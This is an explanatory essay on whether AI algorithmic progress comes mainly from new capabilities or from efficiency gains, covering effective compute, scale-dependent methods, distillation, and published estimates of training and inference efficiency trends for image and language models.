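# Do new AI capabilities or efficiency gains on existing capabilities drive most algorithmic progress?

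## What counts as a new capability, and what as an efficiency gain?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods developers use to build and run AI systems, excluding gains from more or better hardware. A better method can reduce the computation needed for a task that AI already performs, or it can let AI perform a task that no AI system could perform before. In image recognition, for example, Hernandez and Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the computation needed to train a classifier to a fixed accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Chatbots that write working computer programs look like a new capability, since none existed in 2012.

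Whether new capabilities or efficiency gains make up most of algorithmic progress affects what might happen once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. Some forecasters expect a software-only acceleration, in which AI speeds up progress by improving its own software while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. If the algorithms of the past decade mostly reduced the computing power needed for known tasks, such research might yield ever more copies of roughly the same worker. If they mostly made new tasks possible, each copy would also become more able, provided that such advances don't themselves depend on ever larger computers. The answer also affects who can build what. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that new abilities, including dangerous ones, tend to appear first at the developers with the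 most computing power and then spread to everyone else as costs fall.

New capabilities and efficiency gains are hard to separate because one improvement often produces both. *AI software progress*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks the field, describes better algorithms, data and training techniques as both raising what AI systems can do and letting models reach the same capabilities with less computation. The terms therefore need clarifying before we consider the evidence.

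### The curve and the multiplier

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. With the method held fixed, more training compute generally yields a more capable model. Researchers plot this relationship as a curve of capability against training compute, with compute marked in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Pilz and colleagues write it as p = f(b), where p is performance, b is the compute budget, and f represents the state of the algorithms. Algorithmic progress changes f over time so that the same b gives a higher p.

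Separating new capabilities from efficiency gains requires choosing how to measure what a model can do. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a numerical measure such as a language model's error in predicting text, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world. Performance tends to rise smoothly with compute, while capabilities can appear abruptly, as when a somewhat better text predictor turns out to be able to write code. Summary scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index loosely combine the two ideas. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the top score on that index, 166, in September 2026.

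A better method moves the curve to the left, so a model needs less compute to reach the old level. The size of the move is the efficiency multiplier, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one at a stated level of performance. (*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, calls this the "compute-equivalent gain.") A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by its efficiency multiplier. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP by a method with a multiplier of 3 has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount the old method would need to match it. In a 2020 post on the same measurements as Hernandez and Brown's paper, OpenAI compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

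Effective compute is therefore always relative to an older method and to a measure of performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, explains why the measure matters. When performance is measured by prediction error, effective compute is about as well behaved as training compute. When it is measured by tests of what a model can do, effective compute may jump when a new ability appears. Testers must also decide which ways of prompting to allow, such as showing the model solved examples first or letting it reason step by step before answering. On these tests, a little extra training or a better prompt can count as a large rise in effective compute.

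Runtime efficiency is how much work of a given quality a trained model does per unit of compute. It rises with training efficiency, though not one for one. Suppose a better method lets a model half the size match the old one. The smaller model then uses half as much compute to produce each word. Training it takes only about a quarter as much compute, because each training example takes half the compute and, under the scaling rule that DeepMind published in 2022, the smaller model needs half as many examples. Some other improvements speed up training and use equally, so Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings between a twofold and a fourfold gain in runtime efficiency.

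### One improvement, two uses

A developer with a better method can match the last model's performance with fewer resources, or use the same resources to train a better model. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) called these the access effect and the performance effect. That paper covered methods that need less data, and Pilz and colleagues applied both terms to compute. On the graph, the access effect is a move left from the old curve to the new one, and the performance effect is a move up from the old curve to the new one.

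In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, supposes for illustration that a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. A twofold efficiency improvement would then cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million and the 60% model to $50 million. If each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, a developer who kept spending $100 million would get a model that solves about 66%. Amodei thinks the leading companies put the entire saving into smarter models, because a more intelligent system is worth so much to them. That seems right for companies at the frontier (the highest capability any AI system has reached at a given date), but it can't be right for a small developer who could never afford the old price and just wants the cheaper model. So the same improvement may count as a new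 capability for one firm and a cost saving for another.

A better method can run out of room either to raise capability or to lower cost. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, as Pilz and colleagues note, so a better method can now do little there except lower the cost. Davidson and Houlden suspect there is much less room to cut the cost of a fixed capability than to raise capability at a fixed cost. The cost can only fall so far; nobody is going to train a human-level AI, for example, with the compute GPT-4 used to produce a single word.

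### When the curves are not parallel

Treating an improvement as a leftward shift of the curve assumes that the new curve is parallel to the old one. Often it isn't, and then no single multiplier describes the improvement. In an invented example, the old method scores 10(log10 C − 20) at training compute C, and the new one scores 15(log10 C − 21). The new method gains fifteen points for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with ten for the old one, but it needs ten times as much compute to score above zero.

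| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method's score | New method's score | Compute the old method needs for the new score | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 30 | 30 | 10^23 | 1 |
| 10^24 | 40 | 45 | 10^24.5 | about 3 |
| 10^25 | 50 | 60 | 10^26 | 10 |
| 10^26 | 60 | 75 | 10^27.5 | about 32 |

The multiplier is the square root of C/10^23, where C is the compute given to the new method, so it grows with compute. Below 10^23 FLOP it is less than one. A laboratory that tried the new method at 10^22 FLOP would get a score of 15, compared with 20 for the old method, and might well abandon the idea.

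If both methods had gained ten points per tenfold increase in compute, the multiplier would have been the same at every scale. Forethought calls such an improvement scale-independent. For example, it might give a twofold gain at both 10^15 and 10^25 FLOP. A scale-dependent improvement might give a twofold gain at 10^15 FLOP but a thousandfold gain at 10^25. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between compute-independent and compute-dependent innovations.

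If a new method changes the slope, its efficiency gain depends on the score at which it is measured. Suppose a laboratory has 10^26 FLOP to spend, and its old method scored 60 with that budget. The new method reaches 60 with 10^25 FLOP, a tenfold saving. With the full budget, it reaches 75, which the old method could match only with about 32 times as much compute. The efficiency gain is therefore tenfold at a score of 60 and about 32-fold at 75.

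Slope changes can also make one old idea look like a series of new ones. Suppose the laboratory adopts the new method at 10^24 FLOP, then scales up to 10^26 over several years without changing anything else. Its multiplier over the old method rises from 3 to 32, which would be recorded as a tenfold improvement in algorithms even though the algorithms did not change in those years. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), reasonably calls this way of counting "super confusing". Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that something similar happened when language models moved from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer.

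### Is every new capability an efficiency gain under another name?

One could argue that there is no real distinction between new capabilities and efficiency gains, because the old method could have reached any score the new one reaches if given enough compute. A "new capability" would then be an efficiency gain that the developer chose to use to reach a higher score.

The argument holds in the table. The old method can't reach a score of 75 with 10^26 FLOP, but it can with 10^27.5. Whether 75 is a new capability then depends on budgets. If some company could have afforded 10^27.5 FLOP, the ability was already available at a high price. Otherwise the ability is new, and the multiplier of 32 describes a training run that never took place. Large multipliers in practice often describe such hypothetical runs. Hernandez and Brown point out that one can extrapolate an old method's scaling curve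 to estimate gains that would be too expensive to observe directly. This is sensible, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the extrapolation.

Now suppose that the old method levels off at a score of 50, which it reaches with 10^25 FLOP. The new method needs about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to score 50, so the multiplier there is a little under 5. No amount of compute gets the old method to 51, so there is no multiplier at that score, and the claim that every new capability is an efficiency gain fails. This causes trouble in practice because results below the ceiling don't reveal that it exists. A researcher who had run the old method only up to a score of 45 would see a straight line, extend it, and wrongly report that the new method was 32 times more efficient at a score of 75.

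Some advances look more like new capabilities than efficiency gains. Byrnes considers training on human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, handling images and sound as well as text, and connections to tools important but "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. This group is probably too broad. A small model trained on human feedback can match a larger one without it on many tests, which gives an efficiency multiplier for those tests. But a model that accepts only text can't describe a photograph, however large it grows, so there is no multiplier for that ability.

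Davidson and Houlden ran into this problem in their own forecast. They wrote that getting thirty years of AI progress in one year would take either about thirty orders of magnitude of further efficiency gains or a major paradigm shift that brought massive progress without much increase in effective compute. A reader objected that the second option made no sense, because effective compute is measured by how much compute the old paradigm would have needed to match the new capabilities, so it rises by definition when capabilities improve. The reader asked whether that amount was supposed to be infinite.

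Davidson replied that the answer depends on which paradigm one measures by. Suppose each doubling of compute in a new paradigm added as much capability as a thousandfold increase adds today. Progress that would take more than ten orders of magnitude of effective compute in the old paradigm could then measure as only a couple in the new one. A doubling is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude and a thousandfold increase is three, so the same gain takes a tenth as many orders of magnitude in the new paradigm. The table shows a milder case, in which going from 30 to 75 takes 4.5 orders of magnitude with the old method and three with the new.

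The reply is coherent, but it abandons the ordinary definition of effective compute, which uses a fixed older method as the baseline. Under that definition, the reader was right that effective compute rises sharply. The reader's guess about infinity describes a different kind of paradigm shift, one that passes a ceiling. Either kind is possible. Any estimate in orders of magnitude needs to state its baseline method, because the same progress can amount to ten orders of magnitude or one, depending on the baseline.

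### A task that succeeds once in ten thousand tries

One participant in the wider debate over software-only acceleration complained that forecasters conflate greater efficiency at known tasks with greater ability to do new useful tasks. The participant said the two could differ in important ways, even if the ability to do new tasks is hard to define formally. They also gave some reasons why conflating the two might be tolerable.

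The boundary between a new capability and an efficiency gain is fuzzy. Whether a model that succeeds at a task 0.01% of the time can do that task depends largely on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. If the task is to write a program that passes a set of automatic tests, a user can let the model keep trying until it succeeds, which takes 10,000 attempts on average. A newer model that succeeds half the time needs two. Assuming each attempt costs the same, the newer model is 5,000 times more efficient at a known task, and calling this a new capability adds little. But if nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one without redoing the whole task, 10,000 attempts by the older model produce one good answer that nobody can find. In that case the newer model can do something that the older one, for practical purposes, could not.

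If a task has ten independent parts and a model succeeds at each one 0.01% of the time, the model working alone would complete the whole task about once in 10^40 tries, which is effectively never. If a human supervisor checks each part and has the model retry it until it succeeds, the model would finish after about 100,000 attempts at individual parts. The model and the task are the same in both cases. So whether an improvement makes a new task possible or an old one more efficient can depend on the checks and human help around the model, which graphs of capability against training compute don't show.

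Another reason for tolerance applies only to self-improvement. Perhaps AI systems will become able to do every task that improving AI requires, though inefficiently, and will then need only efficiency gains. The person who raised this possibility called it a stronger assumption than most people make. A weaker version is that AI would learn to do the missing tasks along the way and soon do each one efficiently. New capabilities have arrived rapidly, so it is not unreasonable to treat the need for them as a minor slowdown. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because those capabilities arrived while training compute was growing several-fold a year, and software-only acceleration by definition excludes that growth.

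### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one, also breaks the usual definition of efficiency. Epoch AI, in an essay on software progress, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. Most people count only the student's compute, which gives an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. Counting the teacher's as well brings the total to 103% of BERT's training compute, for a slightly worse model. Both methods are defensible, because the teacher has to be trained first, but a developer can then use it to train many students with little additional compute for each.

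A bigger problem than the accounting is that distillation only saves compute. An ordinary improvement can either save compute or produce a more capable model on the same budget, and the idea of effective compute relies on this. Epoch AI observes that if the largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP, distillation shifts the curve to the left but doesn't give anyone with 10^25 FLOP a model more capable than the ones that already exist. In the invented example, a student might match the 75-point model with 10^24.5 FLOP where its teacher took 10^26, a multiplier of 32. At a budget of 10^26 FLOP, the new method's formula then predicts a score of almost 98, but the best score in the world is still 75.

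This makes distillation about as close to a pure efficiency gain as AI research gets, but it still depends on new capabilities. Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main reason why running a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper, because when the biggest models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too. If so, advances at the frontier are one cause of the falling cost of running less capable models, and crediting the savings to efficiency research alone would leave out that cause.

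### Tick and tock

The idea that new capabilities come first and efficiency gains follow goes back at least to the 2020 post by OpenAI, which described some types of AI research as advancing in two stages. OpenAI called them the "tick" and the "tock", borrowing the terms from the semiconductor industry. In the tick, researchers obtain a new capability, typically using a large amount of compute. In the tock, they refine it to make it much more efficient to deploy.

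The post also showed that the available measurements are lopsided. Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 starts from AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. It includes only efficiency gains made after AlexNet had demonstrated the capability. OpenAI said the analysis did not try to quantify the progress AlexNet itself represented. It suggested that when a capability first appears, algorithmic breakthroughs may have reduced the resources required from "totally infeasible" to "merely high". It thought new capabilities generally make up a larger share of overall conceptual progress than the efficiency gains it had measured. This opinion deserves some weight because OpenAI had measured those gains carefully. But conceptual progress has no unit, and a fall from "totally infeasible" to "merely high" could be a factor of a hundred or a trillion.

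Amodei, whose team at OpenAI published the 2020 measurement, has since objected to the popular version of the two-stage story, in which something is expensive at first and then gets cheap. Amodei argues that this version treats AI as a single product of constant quality, when developers actually spend each saving on building more capable systems. The objection doesn't really contradict the 2020 account, because the price of any one capability can fall for years while total spending rises as developers move on to the next.

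Elsewhere in the same essay, Amodei separates improvements that shift the curve from the rarer occasions when developers start scaling up something new. His example of the latter is using reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to teach a model to reason at length, which became a focus of the field in 2024. Amodei wrote that, at the start, spending $1 million on this stage instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. Developers therefore got a new capability for the price of an efficiency gain, although they needed an expensive pretrained model to start from.

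### Three questions in one

The question of which kind of gain drives most algorithmic progress can mean at least three things, which may have different answers. One is whether the compute multipliers behind new capabilities are larger than those that reduced the compute needed for existing capabilities. This has a numerical answer wherever the old method's performance keeps improving with more compute, as long as the number is reported with its baseline and scale.

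How much money an advance is worth is a separate question, and a large efficiency multiplier doesn't settle it. A thousandfold cut in the cost of reading handwritten digits would be worth very little, because reading a digit already costs almost nothing. A twofold multiplier could be worth a great deal if it let a coding model that needed constant supervision work alone.

Which kind of gain matters more for AI that improves itself depends on how much each adds to the research AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when a developer can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same hardware, or when the AI has become more capable by an amount that speeds up progress as much as doubling the copies would. They admit that converting capability into copies takes speculative assumptions, and this conversion determines how many extra copies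 a smarter AI researcher is equivalent to. The scale of training matters too. In the invented example, a laboratory that can never train with more than 10^24 FLOP gets a multiplier of 3 from the new method, and the multiplier will stay at 3 unless someone there has another idea.

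## How fast do existing AI capabilities become cheaper?

Efficiency multipliers are easiest to measure for capabilities that AI already has, because the new system can be compared with an older one. Most measurements show that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls several-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can restrain advanced AI, gives the range of published estimates as 3× to 60× a year, where 3× means that a developer needs a third as much compute after twelve months. Over five years, 3× a year compounds to about 240×, and 60× a year to nearly 800 million×.

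### Two ways of measuring

One way to measure the rate is to find the least compute anyone had used to reach a given level of performance by each date, then draw a line through the points. In an Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It assumes little about how AI works, but it does assume that the compute figures are right, that the test is equally fair to old and new models, and that the first model to reach the level was reasonably efficient. Because the line follows the model that used the least compute at each date, one estimate that is far too low can set the whole trend. Short gaps between models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute, which works out to a 5^12-fold reduction per year, or about 240 million-fold.

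The other way is to collect many models of different sizes and dates and fit an equation that predicts performance from compute and date. Any improvement that compute doesn't explain counts as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the economic growth that labour and capital don't explain.

The statistical approach uses much more of the data, and it gives an estimate even for levels that only the newest models have reached. But researchers have to assume a shape for the curve, and they usually also assume that algorithms improve at a steady exponential rate, that every laboratory has equally good algorithms on a given date, and that the multiplier is the same at every scale. The assumption about laboratories is a simplification, and the assumption about scale fails whenever a new method changes the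 slope of the curve.

### Image recognition, translation and games

Hernandez and Brown used the fixed-level approach to get their factor of 44, measuring how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet named the right object among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test images, and took about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train. By OpenAI's figures, GoogLeNet reached the same accuracy in 2014 with 4.3 times less compute, ShuffleNet in 2017 with 21 times less, and EfficientNet in 2019 with 44 times less, or about 6 × 10^15 FLOP. The researchers mostly used open-source reimplementations of these networks and counted only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

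This amounts to halving the compute needed about every 16 months, or a 1.7× efficiency gain per year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses the 16-month figure as its historical rate for algorithms. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015, halved about every 17 months, so the result doesn't seem to be specific to AlexNet's level of accuracy.

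OpenAI found faster gains over shorter periods in other fields. In English-to-French translation, the transformer beat a three-year-old system with 61 times less training compute, a gain of about 3.9× a year. In the board game Go, AlphaZero matched its predecessor a year later with 8 times less compute. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI surpassed its champion-beating system three months later with 5 times less compute. Repeated every three months, a fivefold gain would come to 625× a year, but three months is too short to establish a trend, and the original run had probably left many easy efficiency gains. OpenAI said it had too few data points to know whether these rates would hold for other tasks.

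Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch, applied the statistical approach to image recognition in 2022. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 months, which is about 2.5× a year. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of roughly 650 over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet, rather than 44. But their 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes the 16-month figure, so the two results may not conflict. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses this interval in a later calculation.

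The gap, if it is real, could plausibly arise because the two studies measured different things. Hernandez and Brown held accuracy at AlexNet's 2012 level and measured how little compute later methods needed to reach it. Erdil and Besiroglu used networks from across the range of accuracy, including the moving frontier, so their estimate also depends on how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the new ones. Researchers trying to set accuracy records have little reason to reduce the compute needed for a level the field passed years ago. A method that makes better use of large amounts of compute will also have a larger advantage at the frontier than at AlexNet's level.

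### Language models

The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predict text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a widely used text collection. The models' training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

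Ho and colleagues started from DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, which gives a model's prediction error as E + A/N^α + B/D^β. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. They replaced N and D with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a billion-parameter model from 2020 counts as bigger than one from 2015. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. For example, if each doubled every 17 months, effective compute would double every 8.5 months.

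"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency improves 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval of about 1.8× to 6.3×. The paper tests around 90 versions of the equation behind this estimate. Pooling the ten that predicted best gives a similar median but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

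If the estimated rate held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Ho and colleagues observed no compute saving close to that size in their data, and they warn that their work gives no compelling evidence that an extremely small model could now match a very large one.

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker measured practical ability instead of text prediction, using the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. They assumed that this length grows in proportion to effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and separated the contribution of algorithms from that of bigger training runs. Tadepalli reports their 2025 estimate of the algorithmic contribution as 1.27 natural-log units a year, or about 3.6×, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×.

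It is hard to compare models over long periods using a single test because models soon score near 100% on it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, which later became the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that capability equals k × log(training compute) + b, where k is how much capability a given increase in compute adds and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

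Finding k required families of models that differed in size but shared a training recipe. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b for the best models rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual multiplier is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

The estimate depends heavily on k, which is based on only three model families. A smaller k means that compute explains less of the improvement, so more of it is attributed to algorithms. The estimate is 4× a year using Llama 2 and 20× using Llama 3.1. Allowing for error within each family, the range is 1× to 50×. As a check, the same group tried the lines-on-a-graph approach and got a central estimate of 10×, with a range of 2× to 400×.

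### Laboratories have different algorithms

A more basic objection is that the statistical approach treats all laboratories as equally good. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work, which can bias the estimate in either direction.

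If the laboratories with the best algorithms also have the most data, the equation will attribute to data improvements that came from algorithms. That leaves less improvement over time to attribute to algorithms, so the estimated rate of algorithmic progress will be too low. If laboratories with excellent algorithms instead lead the field on modest budgets while weaker rivals compensate with scale, the equation will underestimate the effect of data and the estimated rate will be too high. In one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in a case of the first kind and 93% in a case of the second.

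Whitfill also found a hint that the actual error is large. The exponent on data (β in the scaling law) is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, but the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. If that correction applied to the whole result, the halving time would be over six years rather than 8.4 months. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the sizes of the models in its data.

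Whitfill is clearly right that laboratories differ. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. But even after estimating a separate efficiency level for each major developer, they found that progress shared across the field raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. That is about 3.4× a year, measured from the middle of their first period to the middle of their last.

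This makes a ninefold error look unlikely, but it doesn't fully answer Whitfill, because a developer's efficiency can change over time and the equation treats it as fixed. Even after adjusting for developer and date, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models near the top and bottom of the range. Comparing two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, avoids some of the problem. They took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI derives a rate of 2× to 5× a year from this comparison and the scores of other GPT models.

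### Catching up

The 60× estimate at the top of the published range comes from a December 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher, which Epoch AI includes in its survey of estimates. The analysis concerns how fast others can match a capability that someone has already reached. Scher scored language models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten tests. At every fifth point on the index, Scher drew a line through the models that each reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model.

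The lines' estimates ranged from about 2× a year at one level to 30,000× at another. Their weighted average, taken in logarithms, was 57×, which Scher rounded to 60×, and their median was 16×. Scher's best guess, which also drew on other evidence, was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese developer Qwen. The newer one came out about seven and a half months after the older one and scored higher with about 11 times less training compute, which implies that the training compute needed fell by roughly 46× a year. But the newer model worked through problems at length before answering, and generated about seven times as many words and word fragments on the index's tests. The extra compute needed to run it therefore offset some of the saving in training.

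One critic argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers were widely thought to have made up for mediocre algorithms with enormous amounts of compute. Matching an inefficient model with less compute is weak evidence of how fast the best algorithms are improving. Grok 3 did start one of the steepest lines, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in the same band with much less estimated compute about a week after Grok 3's release, too soon for progress in the field to explain the difference.

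Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the specific claim had been wrong but still thought the method unreliable, because some variants of it gave rates barely above 1× and others gave rates in the billions. The critic also thought that training aimed at the tests had raised newer models' scores. By the end of the exchange, the two had fairly similar forecasts. The critic expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold over the following year, and Scher expected about 20-fold. The median is the better summary of the analysis because a single odd pair of models can't move it much.

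Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because a follower knows that the capability is possible and often knows roughly how the leader achieved it. A follower can also distil the leader's model. In addition, the first developer to reach a new level of capability usually prioritizes getting there over efficiency, which tends to leave waste that others can remove.

In the 809-model comparison, the compute needed for a modest score on a hard knowledge test fell 50-fold among major developers between January 2023 and March 2025, and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. These are rates of roughly 6× and 60× a year. Over the same period, the training compute of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. The 60× rate is for matching an existing capability, so it gives no reason to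 expect that a laboratory with a fixed budget could improve the best model as if its compute had grown 60-fold a year.

### Which rate to believe

Here are the main estimates for language models, as the fall each year in the compute needed for a given level of performance:

| Estimate | What it covers | Central rate | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3× (95%) |
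| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Length of tasks completed | 3.6× | 2×–37× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined test scores | 6× | 1×–50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) | 2×–200× (80%, around a best guess of 20×) |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | Progress shared by all developers | about 3.4× | not given as an annual rate |
| Ho's judgement, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2×–50× (80%) |
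| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running models | 2.5× | 1.5×–7.5× (95%) |

Ho's figure of 10× is a judgement from February 2026, and Ho says it might change from one day to the next. It is higher than the 2024 result partly because it includes post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. There is too little public data on post-training compute to measure its trend properly. Amodei's 2025 guess, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, was about 4×.

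The newest figure, Tadepalli's weighted average of 2.5× from October 2026, is also the lowest. Tadepalli wanted to estimate how fast automated researchers become cheaper to run, so gave half the weight to a study of the prices of using models. Tadepalli split the other half equally among the 2022 image-recognition result, the 2024 language-model result, and an estimate that covers only gains that don't depend on scale. That last estimate is barely above zero, and without it the average would be about 3×.

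Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what each author counted. About 3× a year is a reasonable estimate for pretraining. The rate is probably higher when post-training and distillation are included, but the evidence is too weak to say how much higher. It is also unclear how much of the gain would have occurred if training budgets had stayed fixed. Budgets grew about fourfold a year over the same period, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on older designs suggest that this growth may have driven much of the measured algorithmic progress.

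### The price of using a model

Most users never train a model, so they care more about the price of running one. For a given capability, that price has fallen even faster than the compute needed for training. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. According to Stanford's AI Index, the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on a broad knowledge test fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or roughly 17-fold a year.

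These figures overstate algorithmic progress because prices also fall when chips improve and when sellers cut their margins to compete. Prices are also usually quoted for a fixed amount of text, but reasoning models produce far more text per question because they work through a problem at length before answering. Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it. Tadepalli cites an estimate that each tenfold saving in running a model takes ten to a hundred times more training compute.

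Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They multiplied the price of text by the amount each model used to complete a test, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. They then analyzed open-weight models separately. Any company can download these models and sell access to them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them, and their price trend should mostly reflect technology. Finally, they divided out the improvement in chips.

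The table below shows their results for graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The row for market competition is the fall in price for all models divided by the fall for open-weight models.

| Annual fall in price | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |

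Competition explains most of the difference between the two subjects, and the contribution of algorithms is nearly the same in both. The algorithmic contribution is also close to the 2024 estimate for training compute, as one would expect if better methods save compute in both training and use. However, "algorithms" here includes better data and distillation.

The result depends heavily on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model in their data, the price for science questions fell only 1.2× a year, which is less than the improvement in chips alone. They suggest that many developers were aiming for something other than a low price on these tests, such as speed. They had just 13 data points for a test of fixing real software faults, and their interval includes the possibility of no progress.

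Prices also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On the science questions, the price of a score in the top band fell 31× a year, compared with 1.7× in the bottom band. Models had only recently reached the top band, so this may again reflect later models removing the inefficiency of the first ones to reach a score. The cost of running the best model at the time rose by 3× to 18× a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. With the price held constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast as they did when price was ignored.

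### Tasks with no earlier price

Measuring any of these rates requires an earlier system that could do the task. In Scher's data, no model had yet reached the highest level, 65 points, with less training compute than the first model that reached it, so its rate could not be calculated. The same would have been true of every lower level when a model first reached it. Work that achieves a new capability level therefore enters these measurements only afterward, as the baseline for efficiency gains.

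The statistical approach uses an equation that assigns a multiplier even to the newest models, but that multiplier often describes a hypothetical run of the old method. The factor of 22,000, for example, never appears in the 2024 study's data. Such a multiplier would be wrong if the old method had stopped improving along the way.

Putting many tests on one scale helps to rank models, but it doesn't show what it would have cost to solve a problem with a model that fails at it. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 and the original GPT would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. Easier tests can measure the gap between the two models, but not the cost of solving a FrontierMath problem with either one, and doing so may have been impossible at any budget.

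## How much more efficient were new architectures than those they replaced?

Comparing a new architecture (the design of a neural network) with the one it replaced avoids part of this problem, because researchers can still build a network to a 2017 design, train it with different amounts of compute, and measure how far it falls behind a modern one. These comparisons can test the hypothesis that the algorithms that enabled new capabilities were also far more efficient than their predecessors.

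The hypothesis could mean that a new algorithm needs far less compute to reach a level its predecessor had already reached. New capabilities and large savings on old ones would then arrive together, and even developers with small budgets would benefit immediately. To confirm this, researchers would have to find large compute savings at a score the old method had actually achieved, ideally the record when the new one appeared.

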